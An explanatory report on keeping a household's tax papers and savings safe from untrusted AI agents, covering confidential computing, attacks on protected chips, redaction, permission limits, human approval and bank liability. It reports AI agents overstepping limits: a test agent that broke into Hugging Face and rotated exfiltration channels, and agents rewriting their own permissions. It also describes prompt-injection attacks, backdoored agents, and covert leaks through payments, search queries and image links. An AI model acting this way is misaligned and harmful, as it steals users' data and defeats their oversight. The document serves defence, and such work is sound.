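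An agent without internet access can't look things up online. Buterin partly makes up for this by keeping a copy of Wikipedia and a collection of manuals on his laptop, so search engines also collect less data about him. He suggests letting only models without internet access read private messages, while other models do the searching.

Disconnecting the computer does nothing about bad advice, and a false charity receipt can still put a wrong figure on the return.

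### How confidential computing works

Whoever controls an ordinary server can read everything in its memory. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine and blocks the server's other software from reaching it. The encryption key stays inside the processor. The main versions for servers are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has added a similar mode to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large models.

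The user's device needs proof that it is talking to such a machine and that the machine runs the right software. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes how a phone gets this proof. In simplified form:

1. The phone sends a new random number, N.
2. The protected machine creates a pair of keys. It will share the public key, PK, and keep the private one.
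3. The processor signs a report, R = Sign(M, H(PK), N). M is a fingerprint of the software that the machine loaded, and H(PK) is a fingerprint of the public key. The signing key comes from a secret built into the chip.
4. The phone checks that the signature traces back to AMD, that N is the number it just sent, and that M appears in a log kept by an outside company, Cloudflare.
5. If every check succeeds, the phone sets up an encrypted connection tied to PK and sends the prompt. Meta's other computers pass it along without being able to read it.
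6. The protected machine decrypts the prompt, runs the model, encrypts the reply, and keeps nothing after the session.

The signed report is the attestation. Its nonce, N, prevents an attacker from recording a genuine report and reusing it later, and H(PK), the hash of the public key, prevents them from passing on a genuine report with their own key. The public log lets outsiders detect that Meta has altered the software, even when the report gives the altered software's true fingerprint.

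The user still has to trust the companies that make the chips, since a false signature from AMD would defeat every check. The user also relies on researchers to read the logged software and find its faults.

### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows large models only slightly. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), Biderman, Narayan and Ré describe a system they built at Stanford that connects a user's computer to a protected Nvidia H100 GPU in the cloud. Attestation took 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat, and encrypting the messages added only milliseconds.

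The remaining slowdown depended on the size of the model. Averaged over different numbers of simultaneous requests, protection reduced the rate at which the server answered by 22% for a model with 3 billion weights and by 0.3% for one with 32 billion, because the processor has to encrypt everything it exchanges with the GPU and a larger model does more calculation between exchanges. The slowdown grew considerably when the server handled 32 or more requests at once, which is unusual for live chat but common when a company processes documents in bulk.

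The experiment measured speed and did not provide full privacy. It ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with virtual-machine software that outsiders could not inspect, so its users would have had to trust Microsoft. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the prototype for real secrets.

Newer hardware has further reduced the slowdown that protection causes. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, after changes to software and settings, protected models ran almost as fast as unprotected ones. Protection still slows some uses more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which protection slowed a server that had to keep swapping one model for another, as a host with many rarely used models does.

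### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones and laptops. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Apple's own chips and no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose log. Each server replaces its storage encryption keys with new random ones when it restarts, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

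Apple promises to publish the software for every production version, normally within 90 days of logging it. A user's device sends data only to a server that can prove, through attestation, that it runs software in the public log. This improves on zero data retention, where the user has only the company's word. Researchers can search the published software for code that stores prompts, and attestation shows that the machine receiving the prompts runs that software.

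Apple also plans for an attacker who gets hold of a server. It takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each machine, and an outside observer monitors the checks that follow. The user's device encrypts each request so that only a few servers can read it, and another company's relay hides the device's internet address from Apple. Someone who breaks into one server should therefore get only a small share of all requests, and should not be able to choose whose.

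The system now extends to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company won't rely on confidential computing alone there. Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of all the hardware. For any component that could leak user data, chips from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software, so breaking one vendor's design should not be enough to expose user data. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. Axios points out that none of these protections applies when a user chooses to send a request to an outside service such as ChatGPT.

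### Meta's private chats

Meta uses Private Processing to summarise WhatsApp messages and to run Incognito Chat, a private mode of its chatbot. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, Meta promises that no one, "not even Meta", can read these conversations.

An audit before the launch of Private Processing showed how a system can pass attestation and still be unsafe. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the machine read a settings file after the processor took the software's fingerprint. A dishonest employee could have used that file to load code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. In another, the attestation report contained no random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into a machine once could have reused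 its report and keys indefinitely on a fake server.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed, explaining why. Trail of Bits concludes that the faults came from how Meta built the system, not from the basic idea, but expects other companies to make the same mistakes. A small host that can't afford such an audit probably already has some of the same faults.

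SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a more basic weakness, which emerged in July from research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. Attestation proves which software a machine runs, but not where the machine is or who owns it. An attacker can exploit this to divert a connection from the intended server to a compromised one without the user's device detecting it. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's system was among those affected. Meta now publishes a list of the machines it has authorised, which should make it harder to divert a phone's connection to a machine outside Meta's control. The list does not make it harder to divert the connection to a compromised machine that is on it.

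Web searches are a gap in the design itself. The model can look up current information by writing a search query and sending it, unencrypted, to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, shows the user each query, and lets the user switch searching off. It allows up to five queries of 100 characters for each message, which is enough for a tampered or hijacked model to send out all four of the household's Social Security numbers. The same paper claims that prompt injection can't expose data to outsiders because features built on the system share data with nobody else, which is hard to reconcile with the search feature.

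### Attacks on protected chips

Researchers have also defeated the chips' security. Some attacks require opening the server, while others need only control of its software. The table draws on The Hacker News (2025), the summaries in The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, and, for the Fabricked attack, Tom's Hardware.

| Attack | Disclosed | What the attacker needs | What the attack can do |
|---|---|---|---|
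| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access, control of the operating system, equipment costing under $1,000 | Extract secret keys from Intel and AMD chips, sometimes including the keys that sign attestations |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Control of the host's software | Run the attacker's code inside a machine protected by AMD |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the host's software | Read and change memory protected by AMD, forge attestations |
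| DDRop | September 2026 | Brief physical access, control of the host's software, a circuit board costing under $200 | Make machines protected by Intel or AMD use old data, forge attestations on Intel |
| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the host's software, including the program that starts the server | Read and change memory protected by AMD, forge attestations |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Control of the host's software | Read data from machines protected by AMD |

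The harm from TEE.fail goes beyond the theft of one machine's data, because someone who has a chip's signing key can forge a report that describes any software. The researchers used stolen keys to pass Nvidia's checks while running AI models with no protection.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require reading the encrypted data. The researchers placed a small board, which takes minutes to install, between the processor and a memory module. The board made some of the processor's writes fail and suppressed the error message, so the old data stayed in place. The processor checks whether memory decrypts correctly but not whether it is up to date, because these designs leave out that second check to protect large amounts of memory. On Intel chips, the researchers used this to put a protected machine into a debugging mode.

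The software attacks are more worrying for users of remote hosts because nobody has to physically open a server. In *Mior* (2026), the attacker acts while AMD's security processor is setting up the table that records which memory belongs to which virtual machine. The attacker reroutes the security processor's reads and writes to a device they control, so the start-up checks succeed even though the real table has not been set up. *SKYFALL* describes a weakness in the short codes that AMD processors use to guess quickly where recently used data is stored. Two addresses can share a code, so an attacker can pick up data that a protected machine left behind.

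### How the chip makers replied

AMD is fixing the flaws behind the two November attacks. It lists updates dated August 12 for both, and planned to give server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Hosts have to install these updates, and users' devices have to reject machines that lack them. Meta also got this check wrong originally, by accepting the version number that a machine reported about itself.

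AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP was never designed to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) also considers them out of scope. Intel separately advises users to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected, and notes that owners can prove which machines they control.

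Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Companies do sell the technology on that basis. A host owns its servers, so a product that claims to protect data from the host has to withstand someone who can open the case. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers found an earlier attack of this kind, names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server.

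Even so, confidential computing makes most kinds of theft harder. Thieves who copy requests as they enter a host's system, as in the Dragos experiment, would get only encrypted text. An employee could not browse conversations out of curiosity. Apple is very unlikely to attack its own servers to read one family's tax return. Users most need protection from unfamiliar hosts with very low prices, but such a host has less to lose than Apple, and attestation may not stop it if it is willing to tamper with its machines.

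### Removing identifying details

A user can also send less private data to a remote model. Buterin proposes that a small local model strip out private data before passing a question to a stronger remote one. For the tax return, the local model could replace the children's names with "Child A" and "Child B", then put the real names back when the answer arrives. The household then has to trust the local model to find every identifying detail. If the papers contain 60 such details and the local model catches each independently with probability 0.99, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

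Removing names may not be enough, because a combination of ordinary facts can identify a family. Suppose the papers show that the family lives in a town of 20,000 households. If one in 50 has children of the same ages, 400 remain. If one in 100 of those has an income in the same narrow range, four remain, and a receipt from a particular church would probably identify the family. The local model could make the income less precise, but the remote model needs the exact figure to calculate the tax.

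Redaction works better for questions than for documents. The household can ask a remote model how the childcare credit works for a couple with two children, without giving any figures, and have the local model do the calculations. Buterin wants local models to work this way in general, deciding when to ask a remote model for help and how to reveal as little as possible.

### Anonymous requests

A provider can also answer a request without knowing who sent it. A relay hides the sender's internet address, but the provider still needs to know that the sender is a legitimate customer. Apple solves this with blind signatures. In the standard version, the device picks a random token *m* and a random disguise *r*, and sends *m·rᵉ*, where *e* is a public number. The company checks that the customer may use the service and signs by raising the result to a secret power *d*. All arithmetic uses remainders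 after division by a fixed large number, chosen so that *e* and *d* cancel out:

(m·rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ·r

The device divides by *r* to get mᵈ, a valid signature on a token the company has never seen. When the device later spends the token, the company can verify the signature but can't tell which customer requested it.

Buterin also wants to prevent a provider from telling whether two requests came from the same person. He would combine a related kind of cryptography with mixnets, which pass messages through several relays to hide where they came from. The user has to trust that the relays don't all cooperate with the provider, and the extra steps can add delay.

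Anonymity does little to protect a tax return that has the family's names on it. The provider can also link an agent's calls to each other because they contain the same documents. Anonymity works much better for web searches and general questions.

### Computing on encrypted data

In principle, a host could run a model without ever decrypting the prompt, by calculating with encrypted numbers. In a toy example, the owner of the data encrypts each number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Without learning the original numbers, the host can multiply 8 by 31 to get 248, whose remainder is 17. The owner decrypts 17 by raising it to the seventh power and again taking the remainder, which gives 8, the product of 2 and 4.

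Fully homomorphic encryption extends this idea to both addition and multiplication, which is enough to run a language model. The user would no longer have to trust the host or the chip maker to keep the prompt secret. But Biderman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the privacy techniques then available either made replies worse or slowed them by several orders of magnitude. A five-second reply slowed 1,000 times would take 83 minutes, and the household's 60 calls would take about three and a half days. In April 2026, Buterin still considered a practical version far away.

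### A model as a go-between

Sometimes a user wants to keep data from another person rather than from a company. The household will pay up to $14,000 for its roof, the roofer has a lowest acceptable price, and neither wants to reveal their figure first. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (2025), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues propose giving both sides' secrets to a model as a trusted intermediary. The model would keep no memory afterwards, and strict rules would limit what it could receive and output. In the roofing negotiation, it might answer only "a deal is possible" or "no deal".

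Cryptography already lets two parties compare secret numbers without an intermediary. A model acting as the intermediary could also handle problems that are hard to write as a formula, such as whether two researchers are working on the same idea. But both parties would have to trust the model's judgement without a mathematical proof that it is right. They would also need evidence of which model ran and that it kept nothing, so this approach would probably depend on confidential computing or something like it.

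The roofer could also hide an instruction in his submission that tells the model to reveal the household's limit. A one-word answer reveals little, but if the roofer can try again with different prices, ten answers are enough to narrow a $10,000 range to about $10. The household should therefore agree to only one round.

### What attestation cannot settle

Attestation identifies the software a machine is running, but it can't show whether the model is trustworthy. If the weights are public, it can prove that a host runs the same model that auditors have examined, which is better evidence than comparing replies. But if that model has a backdoor, the protected machine will run the backdoor too. Meta lets outside researchers inspect the code of its private system but not the model's weights or standing instructions. If those instructions told the model to favour one bank's savings account, the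 researchers couldn't see that, and every check on the user's phone would still pass.

An agent also needs tools outside the protected machine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that the evidence for Nvidia's protected GPUs mostly concerns keeping data confidential while the model runs, not whether anyone has tampered with the model's tool calls. The chip no longer protects data once the household's agent sends it in an email or enters it in a bank's form.

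| Method | Does the data stay confidential? | Does the model act for its user? | Does the agent resist hijacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model with a connection | Yes from the provider and host, but tools can leak it | Not ensured | No |
| Local model without a connection | Yes, as long as the isolation lasts | Not ensured | It can't send data out, but false documents can still mislead it |
| Confidential computing | Mostly, unless the host attacks the chip or a tool leaks the data | Not ensured, though it can prove which published model ran | No |
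| Removing identifying details | Partly | Not ensured, but the model knows less that it could exploit | No, but there is less to steal |
| Anonymous requests | Hides who is asking, not what they ask | Not ensured, but the provider can't easily single out one person | No |
| Computing on encrypted data | Yes, but far too slow for large models | Not ensured | No |
| Model as a go-between | Yes from the other side, if the answers are few and short | Both sides have to trust it | Strict limits on its answers reduce the damage |

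## How can a user limit the harm an untrusted model can do?

A household that can't check its model can still control what the model can access. Security engineers assume that an untrusted program may do anything its permissions allow, so they reduce its permissions. Matsuoka prefers this to inspecting the model because nobody can say for certain whether billions of weights contain a hidden rule, but ordinary software can check whether an email is going to the family's accountant.

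The limits have to be outside the agent's control. A standing instruction such as "never send the tax folder to anyone" is only text in the model's input, so a disloyal or hijacked model can ignore it. Permission settings don't help either if the agent can edit them, because it can then give itself any access it lacks. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* quotes a complaint that OpenClaw agents could add communication channels and rewrite their own instructions without asking anyone.

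### Data, access and outgoing connections

The easiest protection is to give the agent less data. The household could search its mailbox for messages from the childcare provider and the charities, save them in a folder, and give the agent only that folder. The agent then can't leak the medical results or the quarrel with the brother, though it can still leak everything in the folder. It may also miss a deduction that the family didn't think to look for.

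Precise requests also help. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often prompt injection worked against different kinds of request. With GPT-4o-mini and no defences, a standard attack succeeded in 43% of cases when the user had specified the whole task, 64% when the agent had to find a detail, such as an amount, in a document, and 88% when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained. The last group had only 24 cases, but the pattern makes sense, because "Pay $640 to the childcare centre" leaves less room for a hidden instruction than "deal with the bills in my inbox".

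**Narrow, revocable access** is safer than a password, which lets anyone who has it do almost anything its owner can. A bank can instead issue an access token, a long random code that grants one permission, such as reading the transactions of one account until April 30. The bank checks the token at every request and refuses any request the token doesn't cover. The user can cancel the token at any time without changing the password, but this doesn't delete any data the model has already copied.

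**Separating reading from sending** means that no agent has both the secrets and an unrestricted way to send them out. The household could let one agent read the tax papers offline and another look up tax rules online without seeing the papers. In the laboratory tests of Back-Reveal, the backdoored agents needed to be able to both read and send data to leak the made-up user profiles. Secrets can still leak through whatever passes between the two agents. If the agent with the papers writes the search queries, it can put a Social Security number in one, so a family member should write the queries instead.

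**Restricting outgoing connections** helps when an agent does need the internet. A filter outside the agent can allow only approved addresses, such as the tax office's website. A list of forbidden addresses works much less well. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Matsuoka reports that the agent moved data through public paste sites, file drops and an open relay, and switched to another channel whenever one failed.

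Stolen data can also leave through an approved address. If the mail service is on the list, the agent can email anyone, so the filter has to check recipients too. The filter also works only if the agent's traffic passes through it. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration that Matsuoka describes, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research agent search a Gmail inbox and send what it found to an outside website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it would not have passed through a filter on the user's network. OpenAI has fixed the flaw, but anyone who uses a remote agent still depends on the provider to restrict the agent's connections.

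### A bank password compared with a daily limit

Suppose the household has $25,000 in the bank, and its agent turns out to be disloyal or a stranger hijacks it. The damage depends on the permissions the household gave the agent. In the right-hand column below, the agent can read chosen accounts and, under a separate permission, pay out up to $100 a day.

| | Agent with the bank password | Agent with read-only access and a $100 daily payment limit |
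|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Every account | The chosen accounts |
| What it can change | Often the password, contact details and list of payees | Nothing |
| Most it can steal in a week if nobody notices | Possibly all $25,000 | $700 |
| How the household ends its access | Changes the password and checks what else the agent altered | Cancels the permissions |
| Can it give misleading advice? | Yes | Yes |

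The bank's own transfer limits might slow down a thief who has the password. Sharing the password may also affect who has to bear the loss. With the payment limit, the most the household can lose is

maximum loss = daily limit × days until someone notices

With a limit of $100 a day, an agent could take at most $700 in seven days and $3,000 in 30. Emptying the accounts would take 250 days, during which the household would receive several bank statements. The bank has to enforce the limit, because a compromised agent could ignore its own. If the bank doesn't offer one, the household can put a small sum in a separate account that can't be overdrawn and connect only that account.

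Buterin similarly suggests letting an agent spend up to $100 a day in cryptocurrency without asking. He would also restrict the number of payments, their amounts and any data attached to them, because payments can carry information. For example, a payment from $0.01 to $10.00 has 1,000 possible amounts, enough to represent any three digits. Three payments to a thief could therefore reveal a nine-digit Social Security number for $30 or less. A fixed list of approved payees would prevent this.

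The limit also blocks the $10,000 transfer the household wanted, so one of the adults has to make or approve it. If the agent has recommended the account that pays 3.4% over the one that pays 4.2%, they will approve a transfer to the wrong account. No restriction on the agent's actions prevents this, so they should check the rates somewhere else first.

### Requiring a person's approval

Buterin wrote a small program that controls his agent's access to his email and Signal accounts. The agent can read any message and send messages to Buterin himself. If it tries to write to anyone else, the program opens a window showing the message and waits for him to confirm. He wants to stop a hijacked model from sending scams to his contacts or giving away his private information.

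He tested it by asking the agent to send a scam email. The model refused the first time and advised him to reconsider the second time. He expects subtler attacks to fool the model, so he also wants the confirmation step. He warns readers not to copy his tools and assume they are secure.

Even an email sent only to the user can leak data. Many email programs load images automatically, so a compromised model could send its user an email containing an image whose web address includes the user's Social Security number. Opening the email would send the number to whoever controls that address. Turning off remote images prevents this.

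Buterin wants both the user and the model to approve risky actions. People get distracted, fall for tricks and don't study databases of known scams. Models make mistakes and are vulnerable to attacks designed for them. He hopes people and models fail in different ways. If a person misses one harmful action in ten, a model misses one in 100, and their misses are independent, one in 1,000 gets past both. He would let the user overrule the model, but only with extra effort or after a delay.

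This calculation assumes that the model sometimes makes mistakes but is not compromised. A compromised model will approve its own theft, so the only remaining check is the person, who misses one in ten thefts. A second model from a different developer could restore some of the protection.

### How carefully people approve

People approve many requests they should refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to do more than their users' tasks required. Participants who approved actions step by step allowed 40% of the excessive actions they were asked about (96 of 238). The share was 46% in a more automatic mode and 67% among people who had written their own rules for the agent.

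These percentages aren't fully comparable, because the rules affected which actions reached the person. But among the first 94 participants in the analysis, the overall share of overreach blocked was also 25 percentage points lower with self-written rules than with step-by-step approval. So a household may not become safer by writing its own rules.

If a person approves 40% of harmful requests, an agent that makes five separate attempts has a 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% chance of getting at least one approved. This assumes the person judges each request independently. The real chance may be lower, because someone who notices the first attempt may become suspicious, and people may take more care with their own savings than in an experiment.

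Asking users to approve an agent's actions can fail when they tire of the requests or can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weaknesses in user review were a factor in 105 of them. In 80, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some people switch on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, users couldn't tell from the request what the action would do. For example, a request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the program do whatever its author wrote it to do.

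In a survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to make the requests go away. The sample is tiny, but the habit is dangerous because "Always Allow" also covers later requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in existing products show only one line of code.

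A long record of approvals is poor evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes some repeated approval to habit, tiredness or the need to get on with work. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still keeping to the limit.

Requests that look harmless can also add up to something the user has forbidden. Suppose the parents have told the agent not to share their tax return. It requests permission to save a copy in the family photo folder, and a week later it requests permission to share that folder with a cousin. The parents might approve both requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that an approval request restate what the user wanted, show the combined effect of the actions, and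 cover only the exact action shown, so that the agent can't change the recipient after approval.

Better tools can help users limit a model's permissions. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with the researchers' software as with the alternative. They could also write rules for the software to enforce, such as "never send the w2 file to others" (a W-2 is a US wage form).

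The household can have the agent ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo. Of the 60 calls needed for the tax return, perhaps three lead to such an action: emailing the accountant, filing the return and moving the savings. The adults probably can't read 60 requests properly, but they can read three.

### Closing every route

A set of restrictions can fail if it leaves open one route to harm. Matsuoka therefore looks for cut sets, which are groups of controls that together close every route to a particular harm. A cut set is minimal if removing any one control would reopen a route.

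His main example is the "Order 66" scenario, in which a common signal makes many agents destroy files. The destructive rule could come with a model or skill that they all use, or someone could plant it later in their shared memory. In both cases, the attacker then has to broadcast the signal. The agents could also infect one another through messages. Blocking the broadcast stops the planted rules but not the infection, so the owners also have to isolate the agents from each other. A reliable gate outside the agents that refuses mass deletion would by itself prevent the destruction in all of these cases.

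The same reasoning applies to the theft of the household's tax return. Suppose the agent could send it out through web requests, email or coded payments:

theft = has the return AND (web open OR email open OR payments open)

Withholding the return is a minimal cut set by itself, but the agent needs the return to do its job. The other minimal cut set consists of a list of approved websites, human approval for emails and a list of approved payees. All three controls are needed, because a disloyal model can use any route left open. Disconnecting the agent completely also closes all three routes, but then it can't search the mailbox for receipts.

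### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some researchers have redesigned agents so that instructions hidden in an email can't determine what the agent does. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It uses two models. A planning model receives the user's request but not the emails, and writes a short program that lists the steps. A reading model processes the emails but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and passes data from step to step.

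Suppose one of the adults writes "pay this month's childcare bill". The plan might be to find the latest email from the childcare centre, have the reading model extract the amount, and pay that amount to the centre's saved account. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the tax folder, the agent won't follow it, because the plan has no such step.

The email could still state a false amount. To limit such harm, CaMeL labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against a set of rules. One rule might block any payment over $700 if the amount came from an email.

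Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL and other defences against an adaptive attacker: another model rewrote each hidden instruction over six rounds, based only on which versions had worked. The table gives results for two of the five models in their main comparison. They measured task completion separately, with no attack.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed |
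|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 66.7% | 8.7% | 77.2% |
| PIGuard: filters out suspicious text | 28.0% | 43.9% | 5.1% | 47.4% |
| DRIFT: holds the agent to a plan based on the request | 6.4% | 49.1% | 1.0% | 50.9% |
| Progent: limits which tools the agent may use, and how | 7.7% | 63.2% | 1.5% | 73.7% |
| ROPE: checks where sensitive details came from | 4.4% | 59.6% | 1.8% | 66.7% |
| CaMeL: separates planning from reading | 0.0% | 26.3% | 1.8% | 52.6% |

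PIGuard stopped every attack in a standard fixed set, but more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks got past it on GPT-4o-mini. A defence tested only against fixed attacks may therefore be much weaker than it appears.

Across all five models, at most 1.8% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and none did in the banking tasks. But agents using it completed only 26% to 53% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63% to 90% without a defence. On GPT-5.4-mini, Progent was about as secure as CaMeL and reduced usefulness far less, so the strictest design isn't always the best choice.

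CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for more capable models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested groups of agents on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. A tax agent that found an unexpected wage form from a second job could not look for related expenses unless its plan had allowed for that step.

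The researchers also found a way around CaMeL when agents give each other work. In their demonstration, all three agents used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants that contained a hidden instruction. A coordinating agent copied the text into its request to a third agent, which treated the instruction as a genuine order and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers solve this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. In a larger test, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers caution that stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition.

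CaMeL mainly defends against hijacking and does less about a disloyal model. Ma and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody has tampered with the model. A planning model with a backdoor could write the theft into its plan, and then only the rules on each tool call, or limits outside the agent such as the payment cap, could stop it. CaMeL's software also has a known flaw, in that it sometimes fails to detect that untrusted data has influenced a value it labels as trusted.

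### Is such a restricted agent still useful?

One objection to these limits is that they make agents save people less work, because the agents have to ask permission, can't browse freely and fail at more tasks. Matsuoka accepts much of this. He expects people to disable or bypass a control that blocks most legitimate work, or to add broad exceptions to it. He cites a survey of 82 public OpenClaw configurations, none of which enabled the isolation that stopped AgentWorm, the self-spreading attack on OpenClaw agents.

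Restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness more for some jobs than for others. The household's agent can read a folder, look up some rules and draft a return without being able to pay anyone or write to strangers. Filing the return and moving the $10,000 themselves would take the adults a few minutes, and they would also have to approve an email to a charity about a missing receipt. That small amount of work is worth doing to protect four Social Security numbers and the household's savings from theft.

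The objection is much stronger for someone who wants an agent to run a busy inbox or shop around all day. That person would get dozens of approval requests and soon click "Allow" out of habit. Approved lists, spending limits and short delays before messages go out would suit them better, although these measures would let through some harm that a careful human would catch.

Users can also loosen the limits over time. Raising the household's daily payment limit from $100 to $500 would let the agent pay most of its bills, but would also raise the most the household could lose in a week without noticing from $700 to $3,500. A year of good behaviour is a poor reason to raise the limit, since a backdoor may be set to trigger on a particular date. The household should base the limit on how much it can afford to lose.

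## Who bears the loss when an AI agent misuses money or data?

If an AI agent sends a household's savings to a stranger, the loss falls on the bank, the AI provider or the household. The laws that decide which mostly predate AI agents, and they often leave the loss with the household. The question became urgent in October 2026, when large US banks began to block agents from their customers' accounts.

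### The October 2026 dispute

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on October 22 that large US banks were finding unapproved AI agents inside customers' accounts. The customers had generally given the agents their usernames and passwords willingly, against the banks' rules. Her unnamed sources also described agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions.

The evidence that agents acted on their own is weak. Mills names no customer who lost money, and Morgan Stanley told her it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). One bank executive told Mills that banks struggle to tell whether a user has authorised an agent, so they may sometimes conclude that an agent acted on its own when a customer had instructed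 it.

Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said that a particular agent might try to log in 30 to 50 times a week and that Schwab blocks it (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Earlier that month, he had said there were "not many" such attempts.

Within one week, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Schwab all said that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). They still let approved services read balances. In May, the brokerage Robinhood had instead announced that customers could let outside agents trade shares and make credit card purchases without approving each transaction.

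Bank of America emailed its customers, asking them not to give their passwords to AI agents. The email warned, "If you do share your credentials, keep in mind that you're responsible" (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*). Keverenge points out that the warning does not override federal protection against transfers that are genuinely unauthorised.

Mills quotes no AI company, so her report gives mainly the banks' view. Bank of America says it is working with agent developers on rules for who is liable. California is examining whether large banks unfairly shift losses to customers who use agents, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

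### What the banks stand to lose

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. If the household leaves its $10,000 in an account paying 0.1%, it earns $10 a year. If an agent moved the money to an account paying 4.2%, the household would earn $420 a year, and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds.

Albu describes an estimate, by the chief economist of the investment company Apollo, of what banks would lose if they had to pay interest on deposits that now earn none. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in such deposits, and paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. A loss that large would require nearly every customer to move their money or demand a better rate, which is unlikely soon. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cites technical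 obstacles and customers' habit of leaving their money where it is as reasons.

JPMorgan and Schwab are also building their own tools for customers, which would compete with outside agents. A bank that can't distinguish a customer's agent from a thief still has good reason to block both. But the banks would benefit from a ban even if agents were safe, so their warnings alone are weak evidence of how dangerous agents are. Regulators, who have less to gain from cheap deposits than banks do, have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu.

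### When a US bank has to refund a transfer

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the rule that implements it, Regulation E, protect US consumers against unauthorised transfers. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The consumer's maximum loss from such a transfer depends on how quickly they tell the bank.

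| When the customer tells the bank | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that someone has lost or stolen the card or password | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Also any later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented |

If a thief steals a family's password and takes $10,000, and the family reports the theft the next day, it loses at most $50. Carelessness doesn't raise the limit, even if a customer writes the PIN on the debit card. A bank can't remove this protection through its terms, because customers can't waive their rights under the Act.

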